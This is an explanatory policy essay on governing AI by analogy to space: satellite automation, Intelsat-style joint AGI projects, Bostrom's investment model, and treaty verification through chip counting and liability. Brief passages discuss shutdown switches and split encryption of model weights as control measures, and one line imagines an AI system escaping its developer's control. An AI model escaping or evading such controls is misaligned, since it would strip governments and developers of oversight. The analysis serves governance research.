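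An AI system for identifying attacks on satellites would still raise mostly false alarms, because real attacks are so rare. If one in 100,000 approaches by other satellites is hostile, a system that detects 99 per cent of hostile approaches but also flags 1 per cent of harmless ones would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every true one. Moving away at every alarm would waste some fuel, but jamming or ramming the other satellite would nearly always mean attacking a harmless one, and might start a war.

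Armed forces will still want automation where time is short. If an interceptor has three minutes to reach its target, a person has hardly any time to check whether the launch is an attack or a space mission. Governments could allow automatic evasion and still require a human order for any use of force, but space-based missile defence would make that rule hard to keep.

Software can also affect a war without moving a satellite. In October 2026, a change to Starlink disconnected fast-moving objects over Ukraine, disrupting military aircraft and drones, Democracy Now! reported. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, first blamed the Trump administration, then admitted that he had deliberately restricted the service. A speed limit is a very simple form of automation, but this one had military consequences that no space treaty addresses.

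### Proposals and objections

Governments could agree on right-of-way rules, for example that uncrewed satellites give way to crewed stations, or that the more manoeuvrable satellite moves. The second rule would place most of the burden on companies that fit good thrusters and reward those that save money by leaving them out. Starlink satellites already moved 1,457 times in six months for a single satellite belonging to the company Satellogic. Any rule also needs a fallback for when the satellite that should move does not, and SpaceX's division by time provides one. TraCSS plans a tool to help operators settle who moves, but the tool was not yet in service when KeepTrack described the plan.

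**Shared manoeuvre plans.** SpaceX publishes its satellites' predicted paths every hour and wants other operators to do the same. In six months, it counted about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, according to WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026). Only about half the operators whose manoeuvring satellites it encountered in 2026 shared their paths. Armed forces have a reason to refuse, since a reconnaissance satellite's plan could show an adversary when to hide equipment. They could instead announce only a region that the satellite will stay inside.

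Sharing bad data can be worse than sharing none. SpaceX has received flight paths that ran into the ground and error estimates that were far too small. In the earlier example, if an operator claimed an error of 50 metres instead of 100, the calculated risk would fall from one in 18,000 to about one in three billion, and neither satellite would move.

Satellite operators could log the data their software received, the version that was running and the commands it gave. Investigators could then rerun the decision, even if nobody could explain a neural network's reasoning. Companies would object to showing rivals how their systems work, but they could deposit the logs with their national regulator, to be opened after an accident. A victim from another country would still need that regulator's cooperation.

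SpaceX argues that waiting for human approval might have prevented its satellite from escaping the 60-metre encounter, but five hours is long enough for someone on duty to approve a burn. The staffing cost isn't prohibitive either. At ten minutes each, Starlink's 1,138 daily manoeuvres would occupy about 24 people working eight-hour shifts. A stronger objection to requiring approval is that people who approve dozens of harmless burns a day soon stop checking them.

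Human approval makes more sense for manoeuvres towards another country's satellite, which are rare, usually planned well ahead and much more alarming to the satellite's owner. Requiring a named person to authorise them would give the owner someone to call. Compliance would be hard to verify, but a government that had promised such authorisation could no longer blame its software for a threatening approach.

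### Orbital data centres

Companies are also putting AI computers into orbit, where solar power is plentiful. In May 2025 the Chinese company ADA Space and the research institute Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of a computing constellation. The American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a powerful Nvidia chip that November. Google has announced two test satellites for early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites to serve as data centres, about 55 times the number of satellites now in orbit.

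A computing centre in orbit would have free sunlight but would need large surfaces to collect it and to shed heat. A one-megawatt centre, small by current standards on the ground, would need about 2,500 square metres of solar panels at 30 per cent efficiency. With no air or water to carry heat away, it would also need roughly 1,100 square metres of radiators, because a perfect radiator at 27°C facing cold space on both sides sheds about 920 watts per square metre. Debris would hit a craft presenting 2,500 square metres 250 times as often as a 10-square-metre satellite in the same orbit, though many of the hits would only puncture a panel.

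Traffic would be a bigger problem. If a million satellites each manoeuvred as often as Starlink's do now, they would make about 110,000 avoidance burns a day, far too many for people to review. Three of the ten objects that Starlink dodged most often between December 2025 and May 2026 belong to the early projects of ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab, and those three caused 4,240 manoeuvres in total.

A data centre in orbit would remain under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so a company could not escape national AI laws just by moving its computing into orbit. But it could look for a country with lenient laws to register in, as satellite operators can already do to avoid strict debris rules.

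## Proposals for joint AI projects modelled on space organisations

Some researchers want governments to build advanced AI together instead of leaving companies and countries to race each other. Their most detailed proposals are modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to own a global network of communications satellites. Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill argued for this model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks.

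### Why the United States chose partners

In the early 1960s the American telephone company AT&T was ready to build a satellite network by itself. Congress stopped it in August 1962 by passing the Communications Satellite Act, which the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission describes as "aimed squarely at AT&T". The act created Comsat, a private company whose mandate was to build a global system with other countries. Telephone companies, including AT&T, could own half of Comsat's shares, and the public could own the rest.

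The act reversed President Eisenhower's policy. The historian Hugh Slotten, in *Satellite Communications, Organizational Arrangements, and the Global Context of Entrepreneurial Activity*, attributes the change partly to competition with the Soviet Union. The Soviets had put the first person in space, but the Americans led in communications satellites and wanted a quick success. They also wanted to reach newly independent countries, which AT&T had little reason to serve because most international calls ran between the United States and Europe. Grosselin, writing in a Space Force journal, concludes that three administrations put such partnerships ahead of short-term economic gain.

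The choice of partners also affected the technology. AT&T planned to use satellites at medium altitude, which move across the sky, so each country would have needed an expensive ground station to follow them. Geostationary satellites stay above one spot, so they work with simpler stations. The armed forces preferred them for the same reason, and Intelsat adopted them.

Hadshar and MacAskill stress that the United States had the money and technology to act alone, which is true of the satellites. Comsat raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first one, Early Bird, before the other countries had signed anything. But a telephone call by satellite needs a ground station at both ends. By the time Early Bird was launched in April 1965, Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Brazil and Japan already had stations, according to NASA. Governments also had to agree on radio frequencies. The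 United States could have imposed harsher terms, but it could not have run a global network without other countries' consent.

### How members invested and voted

The Americans kept the United Nations out of the talks that created Intelsat because they feared Soviet delays and expected poorer countries to demand one vote per country. The Europeans negotiated as a bloc, so the Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight. The agreement was ready in August 1964, two years after the US Communications Satellite Act.

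Each member had a quota, which fixed its votes, its share of the costs and its share of the satellites. Negotiators based the quotas on forecasts of international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls of more than 2,000 kilometres, which favoured the United States because it included Hawaii and Guam. The figures below come from the annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). The last column shows the quotas if newcomers received the maximum the agreement allowed, 17 per cent, and the founders' quotas shrank in proportion.

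| Members | Quota in 1964 | Share of the planned $200 million | Quota with newcomers at 17% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% | $122 million | 50.6% |
| European members | 30.5% | $61 million | 25.3% |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% | $17 million | 7.1% |
| Newcomers | 0% | $0 | 17.0% |

Forethought gives the original American quota as 60.1 per cent and says it could never fall below 50.5. Those figures are inconsistent, because 83 per cent of 60.1 is 49.9, which would have cost the United States its majority. The annex gives the quota as 61.0 per cent, and 83 per cent of that is 50.6. The 60.1 may be 61.0 with two digits swapped.

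Members tried to act unanimously and usually did. When they failed, ordinary decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States could pass them alone if members with another 8.5 votes were present to make a quorum.

Fourteen kinds of important decision, including budgets and the choice of satellite, needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. The threshold was 73.5 votes at first. The United States, Canada, Australia and Japan together held only 69.5, so the European members could block a decision if they all opposed it.

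For some of these decisions, the requirement dropped to 8.5 extra votes after 60 days without agreement. The total needed was then 69.5, exactly what the United States and its three non-European partners held. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but not prevent them. The fallback applied only to building the first global system, an important limit that Forethought leaves out. For later satellites, the requirement stayed at 12.5.

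Newcomers weakened Europe more than the fall in the American quota suggests. With newcomers at their limit, an important decision needed 63.1 votes, and all the members outside Europe would have had 74.7. The United States could do without Europe's votes once newcomers held a combined share of only about 4.4 per cent, provided that they and its three partners voted with it. Anyone copying the rule should check how its effects change as membership grows.

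Members could also use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. The agreement did not extend this right to inventions for launchers, which could also serve as missiles. When bids were equally good, Intelsat tried to spread the work among members according to their quotas. Comsat managed the system but needed the members' approval for any contract above $500,000.

### The 1973 terms and the end of public ownership

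The allies accepted American control partly because the 1964 agreement was temporary and promised them new talks. The talks began in February 1969, the year Intelsat achieved global coverage, and produced the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, which took effect in February 1973. Under it, Comsat's management contract would end after six years, and no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the votes on the new board.

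A substantive decision now needed either four board members with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the board regardless of their votes. With 40 per cent, the United States could block a two-thirds vote alone. But it no longer had a guaranteed veto, because on a board of 24, any 21 members could pass a decision without it. To be sure of blocking one, it needed at least three other members on its side. The agreement also created two larger bodies, one for governments and one for the telephone operators that most governments had chosen to represent them. Both gave each member one vote, although Forethought's table describes voting among the operators as weighted.

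Intelsat's 1973 terms let members build separate international satellite systems after consulting the organisation about interference and economic harm. Intelsat could only make recommendations, and it had no say over systems built solely for national security. Members therefore kept their military satellites out of the shared project, which made it much easier to cooperate on the commercial ones.

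Competition gradually removed the reasons for a single public network. In *Telecommunications*, testimony to Congress for its audit office, Hecker (2005) describes how satellites became cheaper and private companies wanted to enter the market. President Reagan declared in 1984 that competition was in the national interest. The company PanAmSat launched a rival system in 1988, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic.

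The new companies complained that Intelsat was immune from lawsuits and often paid no tax, and that many of its owners also decided who could enter their national markets. Intelsat's own managers thought intergovernmental decisions took too long. Congress pressed for privatisation in 2000, and in July 2001 Intelsat transferred nearly all its assets to a company in Bermuda.

A small intergovernmental body, ITSO, still watches over the public's interests. Its job now, according to ITSO (2026), is to ensure fair access to the satellites of SES, the Luxembourg company that bought Intelsat in 2025. If SES misuses the radio frequencies it inherited, the frequencies can be reassigned to another operator that accepts the same public duties.

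### The case for an Intelsat for AGI

Hadshar and MacAskill argue that Intelsat shows governments can jointly build a technology of great commercial and strategic value. Intelsat met its goals quickly, covering the world within five years while the Soviet Union's rival network, Intersputnik, stayed small. They consider it a promising model if governments want an international AGI project, but do not claim that such a project is desirable. For its design, they recommend starting with a few allies, signing an interim agreement and using weighted votes that leave the United States in control of most decisions.

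"Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance" acknowledges that AGI would have greater military value than satellites, and that governments have so far played a much smaller part in AI than they did in satellites. Other differences could make a joint project easier. AGI might bring such large gains that even a small share would attract allies, and the United States depends on allies for AI in ways it did not for satellites. For example, the Dutch company ASML makes machines that chipmakers cannot replace, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips.

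Partners were useful to Intelsat mainly because each new country with a ground station gave all the others another place to call. AI has no equivalent benefit, since a model trained in Texas works just as well if no other country takes part. The allies' bargaining power in a joint AI project would therefore rest on their chips, money and researchers, and the United States could reduce its need for at least the chips and money.

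Intelsat is also limited evidence that countries would share militarily important technology. Its founders shared a technology with modest military value, withheld the launchers, and allowed separate military systems. An AGI project would have to share technology closer in military value to the launchers.

### MacAskill's detailed design

MacAskill turned the idea into a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He expects many of its details to be wrong but thinks a concrete plan is easier to criticise and could be useful if a crisis suddenly changed political opinion.

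The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the chip supply. The project would pay one or more companies to develop AGI, using training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would need the project's permission to train any other model with more than 10²⁷ calculations.

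| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Later buyers | Up to 23% | Countries only |
| Countries that agree not to train frontier models | 10% | Not specified for non-members |

A simple majority would settle most questions. Major ones, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). The draft treaty leaves out the founders' consent, which could let the United States take major decisions alone. Before anyone else buys shares, the founders hold 67 per cent of the equity. If only those shares count, the United States has 78 per cent of the votes. If unsold shares count towards the total, it needs the support of almost every other founder, because all nine together barely reach two-thirds.

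MacAskill also wants physical and technical limits on American power. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. He does not say how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown, so it is unclear whether one small founding country, such as New Zealand, could halt the project alone.

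The project would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that six founders would have to cooperate to unlock them. A standard way to share the decryption key is to make it the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five and give each founder a different point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, but five leave every possible key equally likely.

Locking the weights would protect stored copies better than working ones, because the weights would have to be unlocked for the company training the model and on the computers running it. A government that seized a data centre at the right moment might get the complete weights. The shutdown switches are meant to deter this, but they would help only if someone noticed the seizure in time and the host had not disconnected them.

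### What a module could be in AI

A joint AI project could instead divide its work as the International Space Station does, with partners owning separate parts and agreeing on how to connect them. The station is also the better precedent for cooperation between rivals, since Russia helped build it, while the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat for most of the Cold War.

| Possible module | Interface | Main weakness |
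|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Network links and shared software | Nobody needs it once they have copied the finished model |
| Specialised model, such as one for chemistry | Questions and answers | Partners cannot easily tell how it behaves in rare cases |
| Safety tests | Test tasks and scores | They do not produce a shared AI system |
| Part of one large model | Numbers passed from one part to the next | It makes the model slow |

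Data centres are the closest equivalent to space station modules, since a country can own one and barter its computing time. However, owning a data centre gives a country no control over copies of the finished model.

Specialised models would suit partners who want to cooperate without revealing how their systems work. Japan could run a chemistry model on its own computers and let Canada send it questions. Space station partners similarly tell each other what passes through a docking port but keep the rest of their designs private. But Canada could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, whereas a station partner can't copy another's power system by drawing electricity from it.

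Dividing a single model would come closest to the mutual dependence that held the station together. If American, British and Japanese computers each held a third of a model's layers, a signal would have to pass through all three to produce each piece of text, usually a word or part of one, before work on the next piece could start. A loop from Washington to London to Tokyo and back is about 26,000 kilometres, and light in a fibre takes at least 0.13 seconds to travel that far. An answer of 1,000 pieces would therefore take more than two minutes, even if the computing itself took no time. Engineers could shorten this by having the system guess several pieces at once, and many users could share the system, but each would still wait much longer than with an ordinary model.

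The dependence would also be artificial. Russia could not quickly replace the American solar panels on the station, but a country with enough computing power could train a substitute for the missing layers. Partners would therefore have to monitor each other's computers as well as divide the model between them.

### Keeping secrets in a joint project

Each additional member of a joint AI project gives spies another target, and a stolen model is easier to use than a stolen satellite design. Export controls made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from American military programmes. But withholding the most sensitive technology can encourage partners to develop their own. France's determination not to depend on American launchers helped produce Europe's Ariane rocket, which first flew in 1979.

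Nuclear scientists have shown that rivals can work together on security without exchanging weapon designs. From 1994 to 1999, American weapons laboratories and Chinese nuclear institutes held workshops on protecting nuclear material from theft. Officials on both sides approved the topics in advance, and the American laboratories restricted where visitors could go. In 1998 the scientists demonstrated a model storage site in Beijing, with American cameras, locks and barcodes in a Chinese building. The programme ended after the Cox report alleged that China had stolen nuclear secrets. The same report criticised American satellite companies for the help they gave to China. The exchanges were politically fragile even though they addressed a danger both countries wanted to reduce.

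Encryption standards show when openness can work better than secrecy. In 1997 the US standards agency invited cryptographers everywhere to propose a new encryption method and to attack each other's entries. It chose a Belgian design in 2000, and banks and governments around the world now rely on it. People trusted the method because so many experts had tried to break it. But a participant can also join a shared technical project in order to weaken it. The US National Security Agency promoted a random-number generator that became part of an international standard, and cryptographers later concluded that it probably had a back door.

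Both histories support sharing techniques that stay useful even when a rival knows them, such as ways to protect model weights or test for dangerous behaviour. Rivals could start sharing these without building a joint AGI. The histories offer much less support for sharing the most advanced models, as an Intelsat for AGI would require.

### American dominance and the exclusion of China

Europe accepted a weak position in 1964 because it expected a stronger one later, as its own technology improved. MacAskill likewise proposes renegotiating terms within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But this bargain works only if the leader's advantage shrinks. If AGI helped its owner build still better AI, the United States might be far stronger when the new talks began, and its allies would have little leverage left. The allies would do better to insist on firm limits at the start,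 while the United States still needs their equipment.

The Soviet Union could tolerate staying outside Intelsat for so long because most of its long-distance calls were domestic. China, by contrast, already has strong AI developers and would see an allied monopoly on AGI as a threat. MacAskill hopes to attract China as a later member, partly by leaving Taiwan out of the founding group. Intelsat offers a loose precedent, as Taiwan left in December 1976 and China joined the following August, according to the United Nations (1981) list of parties.

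But China gave up very little by joining Intelsat, which sold it a useful service. Under MacAskill's plan, China would have to stop training its most advanced models outside the project. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the equity open to later members, it would lack the third of the votes needed to block a major decision. Beijing seems unlikely to agree unless it thinks it has already lost the race. A project without China might still be worthwhile for the allies, but it could make the race more dangerous.

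### Private companies and the time available

In 1962 AT&T could not launch its satellites without the help of the American government, which controlled every suitable launcher. Today companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips and run the leading projects. A government could hire one of them, as MacAskill suggests, but the others would lose the right to train their best models and would have strong reason to oppose the plan. Congress softened AT&T's opposition by giving telephone companies half of Comsat's shares and six of its 15 directors. An AGI project might have to offer AI companies a similar but much more expensive deal.

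Even Intelsat's pace may be too slow for AI. The interim agreement came two years after the 1962 Communications Satellite Act, global coverage took another five years, and the permanent terms took four years to negotiate and ratify. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. Allies could save time by preparing a text in advance, but they would still be negotiating over a technology whose value kept changing.

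A joint project could also bring AGI sooner, because governments would pay for larger training runs. MacAskill accepts this drawback because a project with a comfortable lead could pause when it found a problem. That argument depends on the project having a monopoly and on its members being willing to stop after spending perhaps a trillion dollars. He only tentatively prefers an international project to well-regulated private companies, and worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power.

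### Bostrom's open global investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a less drastic alternative in a 2025 paper, *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*. Private companies would develop AGI under rules set by their host government, and people, businesses and governments around the world could buy shares in those companies. Foreign investors would profit if AGI succeeded, without their governments having to agree on how to build it.

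The plan's main attraction is that much of what it needs already exists. Companies have shareholders, courts protect property, and regulators can add safety rules, so it could start long before a treaty was ready. It also wouldn't force companies to merge or give up their research. If AGI is only a few years away, these are serious advantages over an Intelsat for AGI.

But owning shares gives little control. A foreign shareholder could collect dividends and perhaps vote for directors, but the host government would still write the rules and could seize the company in an emergency. Host governments might also keep Chinese investors out on security grounds, just as they might exclude China from a joint project. And countries with little money to invest would get little of the profit unless someone gave them shares, as MacAskill proposes.

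Intelsat's later history shows the risk of relying on widespread ownership. When Intelsat was privatised in 2001, its members received shares in the new company in proportion to their investments. By January 2005, four private investors had bought the company, as Hecker told Congress.

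## Proposals for AI treaties and norms modelled on space law

The Outer Space Treaty required less of governments than a joint AI project would, because it mostly listed things they would not do. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at the AI company Google DeepMind, thinks the treaty has lessons for governing AI.

### Harding's argument and Chesterman's reply

Harding (2020), in *Lessons from history*, argues that today's tensions do not rule out agreement on AI, since the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty during the Cold War. She sees the treaty's narrow scope as a strength, because its drafters didn't wait until they could predict every problem and so had a basic framework ready before anyone walked on the Moon. Her 2024 book, *AI Needs You*, describes AI as "a new frontier and a blank sheet for global norms", as space once was.

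The legal scholar Simon Chesterman disagrees, arguing in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) that neither space nor AI was ever entirely without law. The UN Charter's limits on the use of force applied to states before they reached orbit, and the laws of war already apply to weapons that use AI. Existing law gives negotiators something to build on, but governments that dislike new rules can also cite it to argue that none are needed.

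Chesterman's more serious objection is that power over AI lies with companies. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked for 2022. Users have an interest in restraining AI companies but little leverage over them, and the companies have little interest in restraining themselves. Chesterman adds that companies now dominate space too.

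The Outer Space Treaty does cover private companies, so Harding concedes too much in accepting that it did not account for companies like SpaceX. Article VI makes governments responsible for what companies do in space. It was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which had wanted to keep private companies out, and the United States, which had wanted to let them in. The bigger difference between space and AI is that no company in 1967 could reach orbit without a government's rocket, whereas AI companies were already rich and influential when governments began discussing rules for them.

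Harding's example shows that hostile governments can reach an early agreement about a new technology. It is weaker evidence that they would give up something valuable, because orbital bombs had little military use and AI has a great deal.

### Why the dual-use theory predicts failure

Vaynman and Volpe expect limits on military AI to fail because AI rates poorly on both of their dimensions. Military and civilian AI are hard to tell apart, since software that plans a supermarket's deliveries can also plan an army's, so an inspector would have to examine how a system works inside. But AI is also becoming highly integrated into weapons and civilian products, so an inspector who understood one system might learn how to defeat many weapons or copy many products. Governments would therefore allow very little of the monitoring that such limits require.

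*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, applies the theory to general-purpose models at four points: their inputs, their abilities, the products built on them and how people deploy them. At each point, Hickey finds that civilian technology can be converted to military use. A model trained to help doctors diagnose patients could be adapted to sort battlefield casualties, and the more general a model is, the easier such a conversion becomes. Computing power is the most promising thing to monitor, although the same computer can run both climate and war simulations.

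The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that no comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers can partly explain what happens inside a neural network, but not conclusively enough to satisfy other experts, let alone a rival government.

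Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on how states use AI. A rule against using AI to attack hospital computers, for example, would not require anyone to inspect a model. But other states could respond only after an attack, and they would have to find out who was behind it. The pledge against destructive anti-satellite tests is easy to check because radar can detect the debris, whereas a cyberattack leaves much less evidence. Such rules suit visible harms that victims can recover from, so they offer little protection against an AI system that could cause an irreversible disaster.

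### Counting chips

The best reply to this pessimism is that the hardware used to train AI software is visible, even if the software itself may not be. MacAskill's plan for a joint project would control training runs of more than 10²⁷ calculations. If a chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a run of that size would occupy about 320,000 chips for 90 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the chips would draw about 450 megawatts, as much as a medium-sized power station produces. Satellite images can show the buildings and power lines needed for a run that large.

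In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, which inspectors could compare with the developer's records. Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. If a secret training run uses a fraction f of a country's chips, the chance that a random sample of n includes at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With 1 per cent of the chips in secret use, a sample of 300 would include at least one about 95 per cent of the time. But the sample has to come from a complete list, so inspectors would have to track chips from the factory onwards.

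A limit on the size of training runs also avoids part of the dual-use problem. If it covers every large run, nobody has to decide which ones are military, just as a debris rule applies to spy satellites and weather satellites alike. But it would restrict civilian AI as well, so governments would give up far more than they did by accepting debris guidelines.

Secrecy remains a problem even when hardware is visible. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance. Developers and data centres would keep records that are hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if they did not match. Even summary records could reveal how often a company runs experiments or how reliable a country's chips are.

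Daley mainly argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. AI tools that help inspectors catch cheating also help them infer secrets from harmless-looking data. The inspected country responds by sharing less, which leaves the other side less certain and more inclined to demand access. Daley proposes a system that lets the inspected country verify what monitors collected, kept and passed on, but acknowledges that nobody has shown this would work against a determined state.

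A computing threshold also goes out of date. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed for a given level of language ability halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the 320,000-chip model with 40,000 chips drawing 56 megawatts. Models can also improve without further training by doing more computation when they answer questions. The parties would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would bring more ordinary businesses under inspection.

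Governments must also decide how much uncertainty to accept, which no instrument can determine. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that both numbers were political judgments. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

### What past inspections suggest

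*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University, looks for guidance in 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. In two-country treaties, countries inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of cases. In treaties with more members, international organisations supplied the inspectors in 47 per cent of cases. Those organisations used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as countries that inspected each other.

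Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that a worldwide AI treaty should rely mainly on continuous remote monitoring of electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit when something looked wrong. Unusual computing activity would trigger some visits automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful protector.

The historical pattern supports this design less than it seems to. International organisations monitor nuclear plants and listen for nuclear explosions, and remote sensors happen to suit both jobs. A seal shows whether someone has opened a container of uranium, but a power meter shows only that a data centre is busy. The Uppsala researchers acknowledge that the same chips can train a medical model or a cyber weapon. They also expect inspectors to be hard to hire, because existing agencies pay them $80,000 to $130,000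 a year, while senior AI engineers can earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Their study came out of a two-day research event, and its data appear to have gaps. It found bans on interfering with national technical means only in treaties between two countries, but the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which had 22 original signatories, also contains one. The omitted treaty helps their case, because a similar clause in a worldwide AI treaty would be less novel than they suggest.

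### Making states answer for companies

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to authorise and supervise their companies' space missions. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for civilian AI, in which an international organisation would certify countries whose regulation met agreed standards. Certified countries would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified ones.

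Under this arrangement, the organisation would not have to supervise each company, and governments that wanted access to foreign markets would have a reason to regulate their own companies. But the threat of lost trade would work best against small countries. Few governments could afford to stop buying American or Chinese products because either country's regulator had done a poor job.

AI is also harder to supervise than satellites. A launch happens at one place on a known date, and a government can withhold the licence until it is satisfied. A company can train a model in one country, run it in another and let people in many others download it. Governments have so far asked little of companies in UN texts. Chesterman notes that the General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, in March 2024, only "encourages the private sector" to obey the law.

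### Registering models, chips or training runs

In 2023 Gillian Hadfield, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly called for national registries of large AI models. Developers would tell their government, in confidence, how they had trained a model and what it could do. Governments could share some of this information internationally, much as they report satellites to the UN.

AI models are harder to register than satellites. A satellite is one object, and a state can record it after launch because it will still be there. Anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies or retrain it to have different abilities, so a registry of models would soon be incomplete. Chips and data centres are easier to list because they stay in one place and cannot be copied as a model can. Training runs can also be counted if developers declare them in advance, as Daley suggests, but a declaration made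 after the model has spread would come too late to serve as a warning.

Even an agreement to give advance notice might not interest the country in the lead. If it expected a short lead to become a lasting monopoly, it would lose more than it gained by warning its rivals. Daley thinks such an agreement is plausible only when neither side is confident that a short lead would become a lasting monopoly.

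### Consulting before harmful interference

The duty to consult in Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty would be difficult to apply to AI training. A satellite operator can list the spacecraft near its planned orbit, but an AI developer may not learn what a model can do until after training it. Consultation would also reveal to rivals what the developer was building. As in space, the government planning the activity would judge for itself whether it had to consult anyone.

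In 2021 Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a 1972 agreement between the American and Soviet navies. The navies had promised to signal their intentions and stop simulating attacks on each other's ships. A modern version could set rules for how uncrewed boats and aircraft behave when they meet. Other countries could see whether a boat kept its distance, even if they could not tell whether a person or a program was steering.

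Fujimoto and Benz also favour such confidence-building measures, including more openness about military AI research, because they think it may be too early for formal limits. These measures can prevent misunderstandings, but they would not slow a government that knew what its rival was doing and wanted to do it first.

### Liability with and without fault

Space law requires proof of fault for damage in orbit but not for damage on the ground. This distinction is sensible because people on the ground never chose to take part in spaceflight. An AI treaty could likewise let outsiders claim compensation without proving fault, while companies that had chosen to use AI would have to prove fault in disputes with each other.

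Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed liability without fault for some harms from advanced AI, though under national law. He also wants courts to award extra damages for accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 billion accident and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, which gives expected losses of $10 million and $1 billion. No company could pay for the catastrophe, so ordinary liability would make the developer consider only about 1 per cent of the expected harm. To make the developer consider all of it, courts would have to award about $101 billion for the smaller accident.

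Collecting such a sum from a foreign company would be very hard, which is a reason to make its government liable. But the responsible government is harder to identify for an AI system than for a wrecked satellite, which can usually be traced to its launching states. The system might have an American developer, a French company that modified it, a data centre in Norway and a user in Brazil. By analogy with space law, several of those states could be held jointly liable, but a country that only hosted the computers would object to paying for harm caused by a model its government had never examined.

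The Liability Convention's narrow definition of damage would also exclude many of the harms AI is likely to cause. It would cover a factory explosion but not a disrupted election or a manipulated stock market. Canada recovered only half its claim for the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, even though the satellite's ownership was undisputed.

### Reporting emergencies

Article V of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to immediately report any phenomenon they discover in space that could endanger astronauts. China and the United States have taken a step towards an AI equivalent. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to create a way to communicate about AI incidents. They also planned talks on AI for November and an agreement on communication between their armed forces.

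The Chinese statement gave few details, and having a channel does not oblige anyone to use it. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A useful agreement would define which incidents must be reported and set a deadline for reporting them. National laws would also have to require companies to report to their governments, because a company will usually be the first to notice a problem with its AI.

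Governments may still prefer not to disclose an accident. The Soviet Union did not admit to the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident until a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Within five months of the accident, states agreed a convention on early notification. Foreign governments might have no similar way to detect an AI system that had escaped its developer's control, so they would depend more on the country responsible to tell them.

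### Banning one use

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit, but does not ban the weapons themselves, rockets or satellites. The closest proposal for AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone activates them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) describes growing support for prohibiting autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest.

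States dispute the details because they determine which weapons the rules cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted the talks to cover only "lethal" systems, but most states thought this would exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to count only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them, partly to exclude guided missiles. By 2025 most states supported the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but they disagreed over whether existing law already requires such control.

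Compliance with a ban on autonomous weapons would be difficult to verify even if the term were clearly defined. The same drone can wait for a person's approval or attack on its own, depending on a software setting that outsiders cannot see. The ban on orbital bombs could work despite a few hidden violations because a few bombs would not have changed the military balance, but a government could switch thousands of drones to autonomous attack with one software update.

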